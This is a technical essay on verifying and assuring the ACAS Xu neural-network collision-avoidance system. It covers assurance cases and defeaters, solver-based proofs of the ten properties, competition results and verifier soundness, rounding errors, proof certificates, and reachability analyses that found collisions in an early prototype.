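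Ladkin's example refutes the broad version of Fetzer's thesis but not the narrower one. A specification that every program satisfies gives no information about what the machine will do. Similarly, if an nnenum user leaves the unsafe set empty, every network passes. The example also shows that the value of a proof depends on its specification. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, made this point about formal methods in general, arguing that mathematics can at best establish that a program satisfies a formal specification, not that the specification is useful.

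Fetzer is right to the extent that the accuracy premise has a mathematical part and a physical part. The mathematical part is that the verifier correctly analyses the network in its input file. The physical part is that the avionics hold the same weights, perform the same arithmetic, and select the right one of the 45 networks as the previous advisory changes. Engineers have to support the physical part by inspection and testing, which can never prove it. This is a good reason to reject an absolute guarantee, but the mathematical result is still worth using, since engineers routinely combine calculations with measurements of what they have built.

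### Recording the premises in an assurance case

An assurance case combines these different kinds of support into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to require an explicit argument. In the 1990s, engineers began to arrange the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of this method.

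In a conventional assurance case, the lower claims may only make the higher claim likely. Assurance 2.0 requires them to entail it wherever possible, so that a missing premise is easier to notice. Each step can also include a side-claim, usually that the list of lower claims is complete. For the argument about ACAS Xu, the top step would have the form

(side-claim ∧ accuracy ∧ relevance ∧ enforcement ∧ coverage) ⊃ top claim

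where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". The side-claim here is that nothing else could stop dangerous failures from becoming rarer.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the side-claim with a newly installed light. An electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A critic replies that each could be in order now and fail soon. The three claims may all be true, but the list is incomplete, so it doesn't support the conclusion until the electrician adds a claim about the future.

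The four premises about ACAS Xu have a similar gap. If the sensors never detect an intruder, the network receives no data about it, and a collision could follow even though the verifier was right about every decision the network made. The engineers would have to add a claim about detection or limit the top claim to intruders that the sensors detect.

#### Weighing the evidence

Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". If nnenum checks the property requiring a turn when two aircraft approach head-on, the measured claim might be that the tool returned "safe", and the useful claim might be that the aircraft will avoid each other.

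Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure, which the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is its probability if C is false. Let E be the result "safe". If C is the claim that the network always orders a turn in the checked range, a sound verifier would never return "safe" when C is false. The denominator is then close to zero and the evidence is very strong. If C is the claim that the aircraft avoid each other, the same evidence may be weak, because a network that always turns the wrong way would also pass. A proof can therefore be nearly conclusive about the network's outputs and of little value as evidence about collisions.

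#### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 uses the term "defeater" for a doubt about some part of an assurance case. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is inadequate, for example because engineers verified an earlier version of the network than the one on the aircraft. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a simulation in which a verified advisory causes a near mid-air collision.

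For example, a reviewer could attach the crossings in the Illinois group's overtaking encounter to the relevance premise as a defeater. Until someone investigates them, both the premise and the top claim count as "unsupported".

The engineers might answer the reviewer's defeater with one of their own. They could try to show that every crossing was a false alarm, caused by the extra width of the tubes or by a test that ignored timing. If they succeed, they have refuted the reviewer's doubt, and a record of it stays in the case for later readers. If they instead find a trajectory that the aircraft could fly and that ends in a near mid-air collision, the doubt is sustained, and they have to change the argument and probably the system.

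Even a sustained defeater usually leaves the top claim unsupported rather than showing that it is false. Concluding that a system is unsafe because a premise of its safety argument is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A network whose verifier has a serious bug might still give excellent advice, but nobody could cite the verifier as evidence of that.

#### When the case justifies trust

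Assurance 2.0 sets indefeasibility as its standard. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby describes this as being so confident in a justification that one cannot imagine new information changing the conclusion. He presents it as a criterion for justified belief rather than knowledge, which would require certainty that the conclusion is true.

Some doubts can remain if their consequences are small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to consider how likely they are to have misjudged each doubt, the worst that could result, and the combined effect of many small doubts. For example, if a verifier ran out of time on some combinations of property and network, and engineers tested those instead, ten such gaps might be tolerable where a hundred would not be. A case fails to establish its top claim if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or mitigate, according to *Assessing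 confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

All of this depends on people's judgement. The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved, so they may overlook doubts that an outsider would raise. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assigning a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) observes that engineers still search for defeaters without a standard procedure, and proposes seven broad categories as a starting point. There is also no general threshold for sufficient evidence, and methods for expressing confidence in a whole case as a number remain unsettled. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026), after withdrawing their general recommendation of two earlier ones.

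A further difficulty is that nobody understands the individual weights of the ACAS Xu neural networks in the way that the system's designers understand the table and the decision process behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to autonomous systems driven by machine learning, but their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems. In it, they regard near-complete understanding of how a system works as the essence of justified confidence. Without that understanding, a case for the networks has to rely more heavily on proofs and tests of what they do.

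By these standards, the published case study does not justify the claim that dangerous failures become rarer. It gives no evidence for enforcement, it does not name the property that would connect the check to collisions, and the crossings in the overtaking encounter raise a doubt about relevance that it does not resolve. Engineers could more easily defend a narrower top claim, for example that the network's advisories keep the ownship off the intruder's path in the crossing encounter, under the stated model of the aircraft. Even that claim would need evidence that the set of decisions given to Verse included every advisory the network could issue.

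## How far proofs about the network's outputs can be relied on

The accuracy premise requires the verifier's answer to be true of the software that flies. Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern open-loop properties, which describe what a network outputs for a given range of inputs but not how the aircraft then moves. To rely on such a proof, engineers need a sound method, a program that implements it correctly, and avionics that match the network the program analysed.

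### How a solver proves a property

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that breaks the property. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds.

To prove that a network never issues "clear of conflict" in some range of inputs, the user first negates the property, asking the solver for an input in that range that does produce "clear of conflict". The solver also needs the network as a set of equations. The weighted sums are already linear. For each ReLU, the solver uses one variable, b, for the input and another, f, for the output, with the condition f = max(0, b). This condition is not linear, but it splits into two linear cases. If b is at least zero, the unit is active and f = b. If b is at most zero, the unit is inactive and f = 0.

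The toy network from the discussion of nnenum has a single ReLU. Its requirement was never to issue "clear", which always scores 0.5, when x is at least 0.6. The solver would receive

0.6 ≤ x ≤ 1

b = 2x − 1

f = max(0, b)

left = 0.2 + f

left ≤ 0.5

where the last line is the negated requirement. The inactive case needs x to be at most 0.5, which contradicts the first line. In the active case, "left" equals 2x − 0.8, so any x from 0.6 to 0.65 satisfies every line. The solver returns one of these values, such as 0.62, as a counterexample.

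Engineers repaired this network by raising the constant 0.2 to 0.31. The active case then requires x to be at most 0.595, which also contradicts the first line. Neither case has a solution, which completes the proof. In papers on solvers, "SAT" means that a solution exists and "UNSAT" means that none does, so "UNSAT" is the good result for safety.

Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, and Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Reluplex avoids most of the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, by letting b and f violate the ReLU relation temporarily and correcting them during the search. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the range of each variable. In the toy network, x ≥ 0.6 implies b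 ≥ 0.2, so the unit must be active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

These savings let Reluplex solve problems that general-purpose solvers could not solve in the time allowed. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours for each problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

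### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. In their convention the lowest score wins. Property 2 requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, "clear of conflict" (COC) never has the worst score:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ COC score < the highest of the other four scores

Property 3 requires that when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, COC never has the best score:

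1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ COC score > the lowest of the other four scores

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The results, from 2017, were as follows.

| Property | Requirement | Networks tested | Held | Broken | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
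| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC never worst | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: COC never best | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: COC never best | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
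| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on the other five. The proofs for property 1 took almost 110 hours in total, and the one for property 6 took 50 hours.

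Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 failures. The network that broke property 8 was also tested for property 2, so either 35 or 36 of the 45 networks broke at least one property. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 applied only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn.

A bias towards repeating a weak left turn would explain only why weak left scores better than COC. Property 2 fails only when, for an intruder more than ten miles away, all four turns score at least as well as COC, including turns in the opposite direction. The ranking may be harmless if the system issues the best advisory and ignores the rest, but ACAS Xu also uses the scores when it averages over uncertain positions. An engineer who decides that a requirement was too strict should write down the weaker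 one and check that instead.

The network's failure to satisfy property 8 was a clear defect. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

Even a successful proof may cover only a small part of a network's input range. The proof of property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the full range of the network's five inputs. This fraction is not the probability of an encounter that meets the property's conditions, because flights are not spread evenly over the range. Two aircraft at the same height that met those conditions would also be less than a second from collision, too late for a turn to help much. Property 7, by contrast, covers every input that its network accepts, but Reluplex could not prove or disprove it.

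### Today's solvers

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to verifying networks of this size. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each tool proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

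The number of counterexamples rose from 36 to 47 because the competition covers 15 more problems and settles the five on which Reluplex timed out, not because the networks got worse. The 15 extra problems arise because the competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues had excluded some. In those cases, a "broken" property may be one that the network was never supposed to satisfy.

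The three tools use different methods. NeuralSAT adapts techniques from logic solvers, α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on the outputs and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and nnenum follows sets of inputs through the network. Their agreement is good evidence for the 139 proofs, because a bug in one tool would probably not appear in the others. However, the tools are not fully independent, because they read the same network files. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN also rely on the same commercial optimiser for some problems, and nnenum can use that optimiser too.

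The ACAS Xu networks are also small and familiar. The Relusplitter benchmark consists of earlier problems, including some from ACAS Xu, with the networks rewritten to compute the same function but be harder to analyse. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these problems and nnenum solved 11%. A tool's speed on one version of a network is therefore a poor guide to its speed on another, even if both always issue the same advisories.

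Engineers no longer need to be specialists to run these checks. MathWorks has included a packaged example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, with its software since the first 2026 release. The next competition's results were due to be presented in Lisbon in July 2026, according to Wooding's (2026) *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

### Repairing a network that fails

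*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual ways of repairing a network may fail. Engineers can retrain the network and verify it again, but repeating this cycle is not guaranteed to produce a network that passes. They can also use a training method designed to produce only safe networks, but the training may not converge.

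Leino and colleagues propose adding a final layer that corrects the scores during operation. The user writes each requirement as a pair ⟨P, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the order of the scores. For each input, the layer determines which requirements apply and, if the scores violate any of them, reorders the scores to satisfy them all. It keeps the network's preferred advisory at the top whenever a permitted order allows this.

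At x = 0.62, P holds because x is at least 0.6. Q then requires "left" to rank above "clear", but in the unrepaired toy network it does not, so the layer would put "left" on top. At x = 0.3, P does not hold, so the scores stay as they are.

This guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so proving it does not require a search through the network's ReLUs. It covers nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties, all except property 1, which limits a score instead of comparing scores. On three test problems, including ACAS Xu, the extra layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds on modern hardware. That is negligible when a new advisory is due every second, though the delay might be longer on the old processors in certified avionics.

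The layer's main weakness is that it enforces only the requirements people have written down. For property 3, it would replace "clear of conflict" with one of the four turns. The property does not specify which turn, so the layer follows the network's ranking. If the network ranks the wrong turn above the other three, the layer will still advise it. If two requirements contradict each other for some input, the layer returns no advisory. Leino and colleagues regard such an interruption as unacceptable for a real-time, unmanned system such as ACAS Xu, so engineers would need to show in advance that the requirements never conflict.

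### Finding more properties to prove

Ten properties cannot describe everything a controller should do, and writing more by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to find them automatically. For *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) grouped inputs with known correct advisories into clusters, dividing each cluster until all its members had the same advisory. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout the cluster. On ACAS Xu, they found several regions where it did, and others where they could rule out only particular wrong advisories.

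Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, look for patterns inside the network instead. Their tool runs the network on a large set of examples and records which units in a chosen layer are active, or the units' exact values. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each path through the tree gives a rule of the form

σ(F_l(x)) ⟹ P(F(x))

where F_l(x) is the list of values in layer l, σ is a pattern in those values, and P is a statement about the final output. For ACAS Xu, a rule of this kind might be that whenever units 4 and 9 are active and unit 12 is inactive, the network advises a strong right turn.

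Such a rule is first generalised from examples, so it can be wrong. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 2 was correct for all 917 training images that matched it, but for 94.66% of the new images that matched. To turn a rule into a guarantee, the tool calls Marabou, a later solver in the same line as Reluplex. It draws a box around the examples that match the rule and checks, for each other digit, whether any input in the box could make that digit score higher.

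If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy tries again on a smaller region. It first fixes the values in the chosen layer to those of a single example, and then fixes the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers only one input, whose output is already known. A report that Prophecy has "proved" a rule is therefore informative only if it also gives the size of the region.

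These rules also describe what the network does, which may differ from what it should do. If a network orders a left turn throughout a region where only a right turn is safe, Prophecy could extract that behaviour and Marabou could prove it. The user can ask Prophecy for rules about correct outputs only, but it can check correctness only for examples supplied with the right answer. For the other inputs in the region, Marabou proves only that the output is consistent. The rules help engineers understand a network and notice strange behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether each rule is acceptable.

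### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. Anyone can test a counterexample it reports by running the network on that input. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because it comes from a long calculation and running the network on a few inputs cannot confirm it.

The competition's rules reflect this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools give conflicting answers, the organisers side with the one that reports a violation, provided its counterexample works. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

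Two benchmarks address this problem by using networks whose correct answers are already known. SAT ReLU converts 100 logic puzzles into networks, half of which break their property. Six of the seven tools made no mistakes, although three of them left many problems unsolved. SoundnessBench contains 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any claim of a proof is probably a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, NeuralSAT found 30 but claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed SoundnessBench, so the tool's perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on another team's benchmark.

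The organisers scored the competition under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when they ran it on their own machine. The tolerant rule also accepted one that missed by no more than 0.000001. The counts of wrong answers below cover the main track of 16 benchmarks and include claims, made without a counterexample, that a property was broken.

| Tool | ACAS Xu problems solved (of 186) | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
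|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 183 | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 110 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox's result is unsurprising, because its developer describes it as a search for violations and its "proofs" as only high-confidence guesses. The totals for NeuralSAT and CORA rise by 12 and 18 under the tolerant rule, exactly the numbers of proofs they claimed on SoundnessBench, so they apparently received credit for false proofs under the strict rule.

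The same issue arises with NNV on a benchmark of 200 image-recognition problems. NNV reported proofs for 190 of them and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems received both answers. NNV still had the highest score on this benchmark under the strict rule. Its developers explain that for large networks it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicting answers.

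This evidence does not cast much doubt on the ACAS Xu proofs. SobolBox gave one wrong answer on those problems, and no other tool received a penalty on them under either rule. The ACAS Xu networks are also far smaller than those in SoundnessBench, with about 13,000 weights compared with 1.7 million. But nnenum, the tool in the Illinois case study, did not enter SoundnessBench, so its clean record comes from a narrower set of tests. An engineer who wants to rely on a proof should run at least two tools built on different methods and check whether each tool uses "proved" to mean certain or only likely.

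### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without ordinary bugs can give a false answer because of rounding. Computers usually store numbers with a fixed number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 is 0.4, but (1,000 + 0.4) − 1,000 is 0, because the computer rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000.

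Reluplex performs millions of arithmetic operations on a large network, so rounding errors can accumulate. Exact fractions would avoid these errors, but exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues instead measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated the equations if it exceeded 0.000001. They acknowledge that this increases confidence without guaranteeing soundness. The 130 proofs from 2017 are therefore very strong evidence, though strictly speaking they don't establish their results with mathematical certainty.

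The aircraft's computer also rounds numbers when it runs the network, so it may rank "clear" above "left" even though a verifier has proved the opposite in exact arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit such errors. They found altered images that image-recognition networks misclassified, although a verifier had declared the networks robust to alterations of that size.

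Their attack requires someone to look for inputs where the proof only just succeeds. A collision-avoidance system receives most of its inputs from the geometry of the encounter, so a rounding failure would usually have to arise by chance. Such a failure would matter only where two advisories have almost equal scores. These near-ties are common in ACAS Xu, but in many of them either advisory may be acceptable. The danger is greatest where a property forbids one of the two.

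Engineers can guard against rounding error by proving that the property holds with a safety margin. In the repaired toy network, the smallest difference between "left" and "clear" for x ≥ 0.6 is 0.01, so "left" still wins if rounding changes each score by less than 0.005. Such a margin is easy to check, but it requires a reliable limit on the rounding error in the avionics, and a property that holds by less than the margin will fail the check.

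### From the analysed network to the issued advisory

The verifier reads a network from a file, but the aircraft runs a program built from that file. A compiler may reorder sums, combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, or store the weights with fewer digits, and each change can slightly alter the scores. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran the same counterexamples on different hardware and found that some broke the property on one machine but satisfied it on another.

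Larger mismatches are also possible. If an engineer forgot to rescale the inputs of the competition's networks, the resulting proof would be valid but would cover the wrong range of encounters. Comparing the file's outputs with the aircraft's on many inputs would probably catch such a mistake, though it could miss small rounding differences.

ACAS Xu averages scores over uncertain positions, which creates a subtler gap. Suppose an intruder is almost straight ahead and equally likely to be slightly to the right (state A) or slightly to the left (state B). In this invented example, the system chooses the advisory with the highest score.

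| Advisory | Score in state A | Score in state B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong left | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Strong right | 0 | 6 | 3 |

"Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either state, so the network satisfies a requirement like property 3 in both. But it has the best average, so the system issues it. The proof is correct, but it covers the network's output for one state at a time, while the aircraft follows a combination of outputs. The correcting layer that Leino and colleagues propose has the same limitation if it acts before the averaging. A property such as property 5, which requires one particular advisory to be best throughout the range, avoids this problem because an advisory that is best in every possible state is also best on average.

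### Proof certificates and the arithmetic on the aircraft

One way to reduce reliance on a complicated verifier is to make it produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. In the repaired toy network, the active case combines x ≥ 0.6 with 2x − 0.69 ≤ 0.5. Doubling the first inequality gives 2x ≥ 1.2, and rearranging the second gives 2x ≤ 1.19, which cannot both be true. The certificate only has to record that the first inequality should be doubled. The checker does the multiplication with exact fractions, confirms the contradiction, and does the same for the inactive case. It also checks that the proof covers every case.

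If a separate checker tests the verifier's certificates, bugs or rounding errors in the verifier will not make anyone believe a false proof, because a faulty certificate will not pass. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be short enough to inspect line by line.

A proof certificate grows with the number of cases. Reluplex split cases about 37,000 times per network, on average, in its proofs of property 1. A certificate for one of those proofs would need a contradiction for each of roughly 37,000 final cases, and each contradiction could involve hundreds of inequalities. The verifier would also have to record steps that it would otherwise discard. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a future goal in 2017. Kaulen and colleagues still describe requiring them as a longer-term goal of the verification competition, so a tool can currently earn full marks for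 a proof that nobody has checked independently.

A certificate that describes the network in exact arithmetic also does not cover rounding in the aircraft's own computations. Some tools take rounding into account. PyRAT's developers report that its calculations remain sound under floating-point arithmetic, and it solved all but one of the ACAS Xu problems within the time limit, so accounting for rounding seems practical for small networks. But to cover the avionics, the analysis has to allow for the precision and order of operations that the aircraft's processor uses.

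The most thorough option is to model every rounding step exactly. This is much harder than ordinary verification because each multiplication by a weight can introduce a nonlinear rounding step, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, compared with 300 ReLUs. An easier approach is to bound the total rounding error and prove the property with a margin larger than that bound. Either way, the result applies to one compiled program on one type of processor, and engineers would have to repeat at least the rounding analysis after changing the program or the processor.

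## Whether verified decisions keep aircraft apart

The relevance premise requires that decisions satisfying a verified property keep aircraft apart. The ten ACAS Xu properties cannot establish this, because each covers a single decision. An advisory changes the ownship's heading and therefore the geometry of the encounter, and the next decision starts from that new geometry. A different network may make that decision, since ACAS Xu switches among its 45 networks during an encounter.

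A network can order a turn whenever an intruder is nearly straight ahead, as the property requires, and still steer the ownship almost straight into the intruder. Suppose it orders a weak left turn. One second later the ownship points 1.5 degrees further left, so the intruder appears slightly to the right. If the network then orders a weak right turn, the ownship returns to its original heading and the cycle starts again. ACAS Xu's bias towards repeating the previous advisory makes this alternation less likely, but the ten properties do not rule it out.

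The same problem may appear in the Illinois case study, where about half of the tubes in the overtaking encounter crossed the intruder's path although every decision had passed nnenum's check. To test properly whether verified decisions keep aircraft apart, researchers analyze the network and the aircraft together, working either forwards from the start of an encounter or backwards from a collision.

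### Forwards from the start of an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer used forward reachability to prove closed-loop properties of their two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divided the range of situations into small boxes, called cells, and calculated which cells an encounter could reach:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin. These cells form the set R₀.
2. For each marked cell c, use a network verifier (they chose one called Reluval) to find A_c, the set of all advisories that the network might issue somewhere in the cell.
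3. For each advisory a in A_c, calculate R_c,a, a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps one of these regions, along with the cells where a new intruder could appear. These cells form the next set, R₁.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision or the set stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision, the aircraft stay apart for ever, because every later set will be the same.

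In VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the intruder's height above the ownship changes each second according to

h′ = h − v − a/2

where v is the ownship's vertical speed and a is its vertical acceleration. Take a cell in which h is between 500 and 520 ft and v is between 0 and 2 ft/s, and suppose the network orders a descent at a = −12.2 ft/s². One second later, h′ lies between 504.1 and 526.1 ft. If the cells are 20 ft tall, this range overlaps two of them, and the program marks everything from 500 to 540 ft. It has now marked heights such as 535 ft that the aircraft cannot reach from the original cell. As with Verse's tubes, the extra states can cause false alarms but cannot hide a collision.

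For VerticalCAS, the proof succeeded when the ownship accelerated at exactly the average rate for each advisory. The aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically at the moment they lost horizontal separation. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the acceleration vary by 5 ft/s² either way, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft, just above the 100 ft limit. At 6 ft/s² it fell to 12 ft, so the proof failed.

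For orders to climb or descend, a tolerance of 5 ft/s² is wider than the one in the decision process that produced the table, which allows at most about 3.9 ft/s² either way. For "clear of conflict", the proof allows less acceleration than the decision process does. The decision process lets the pilot accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, while the loosest case that Julian and Kochenderfer could prove allows 8 ft/s². It also lets the intruder accelerate at up to about 4 ft/s², while the proof keeps the intruder level. The decision process can accept a small probability of collision in exchange for fewer alerts, but a proof fails if any collision is possible.

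A pilot who responds late creates a different problem. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, near mid-air collisions became reachable. For example, if the intruder is slightly higher, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship then rises past the intruder and the network reverses its advisory, possibly several times. The proof succeeded again after they added a rule that blocks a second reversal.

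The proof for HorizontalCAS needs stricter assumptions. The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, the intruder never turns, and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. The ownship also flies straight whenever it receives "clear of conflict", although a real pilot would be free to turn. Under these conditions, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally while they lack vertical separation. The proof required 14.8 billion queries to Reluval and 227 processor-hours.

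It failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The retrained networks alerted more often and tolerated turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second by either aircraft. The decision process allows the ownship's weak turns to vary by 0.5 degrees per second and the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second.

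The proof also failed under two other changes. With an error of up to 5% in the intruder's position, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. With equal speeds, the errors from marking whole cells made the intruder appear able to get closer than it really could. Julian and Kochenderfer add that the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder with at least as much control authority as the ownship, which could chase the ownship into a collision.

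### Backwards from a collision

A failed forward proof leaves open whether the collision is real. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this difficulty by starting from the collisions. They analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks under assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
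- The sensors make no errors.
- The aircraft either stay at the same height or approach the same height at a steady rate.

These assumptions rule out noise, delay and hostile intruders as causes, so any remaining collision must result from the advisories or from a geometry that no advisory could resolve.

The method quantises the state of the encounter, rounding it to a grid before running the network. The first attempt rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only a finite number of inputs, so a program can find the advisory for each one by running the network on it. This requires no analysis of the network's ReLUs and works for a network of any size or type.

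Bak and Tran divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 blocks. Each block combines a small range of positions, speeds and headings with the advisory that the ownship was following. For each block S, the program works backwards:

1. Calculate P, the set of states one second earlier. The turn rate is constant within each second, so the motion is linear when written in terms of positions and velocities, and the program can reverse it exactly: P = e^(−A)S, where A is the matrix that describes the motion under the advisory.
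2. List the grid points that overlap P. At each one, run every network that could have been in use.
3. Keep only the parts of P where a network issues the advisory that leads to S.
4. If any remaining part lies beyond 60,760 ft, the limit of the system's range, report a path from a valid starting state to a collision. Otherwise repeat from step 1 with each remaining part.

If every path dies out before reaching the edge of the range, the rounded system is safe.

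A path to a collision in the rounded system might not exist in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting state from each path and replayed the encounter without rounding. If the encounter ended safely, they halved the grid spacing and tried again. They proved that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original.

### Four collisions in the early prototype

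The first counterexamples appeared in less than a minute and also led to collisions in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, same height | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | 309 ft |
| Overtaking, same height | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | 254 ft |
| Crossing, different heights at first | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 498.5 ft |
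| Slow intruder, same height | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | about 159 s | under 500 ft |

The overtaking encounter is the most troubling because the network causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and judging by their starting positions, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart if both flew straight. The network issues "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then orders a weak right turn. Over the rest of the encounter, the ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

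Properties 1 to 4 never apply in this encounter because they concern an intruder that is either much slower than the ownship or straight ahead, while this intruder is almost ten times as fast and comes from behind. The networks could satisfy all four properties and still produce this collision.

In the crossing encounter at the same height, the aircraft would have passed about 490 ft apart on straight courses, so a turn was necessary. The network issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest either adding a "do not turn" advisory or extending the range, which would probably require retraining.

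The other crossing encounter breaks the 500 ft limit by only 1.5 ft. The network outputs right-turn commands until the end, and Bak and Tran judge from the aircraft's paths that ending the turns a few seconds earlier would have avoided the conflict.

The encounter with the slow intruder probably has a different cause. The bearing of an intruder directly behind the aircraft can be given as either 180 or −180 degrees, which are opposite ends of the network's input range. When the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, at step 142, the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

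Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, and the slowest intruder in any collision was flying at 928 ft/s. Their backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

### What the counterexamples imply for the fielded system

Bak and Tran limit their verdict to an early prototype in their title and make no claim about the fielded design. Three of their four examples also involve an intruder flying faster than 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s), the upper limit in the real standard. The remaining example has a slow intruder well within that limit, so the standard's speed range would not exclude every failure.

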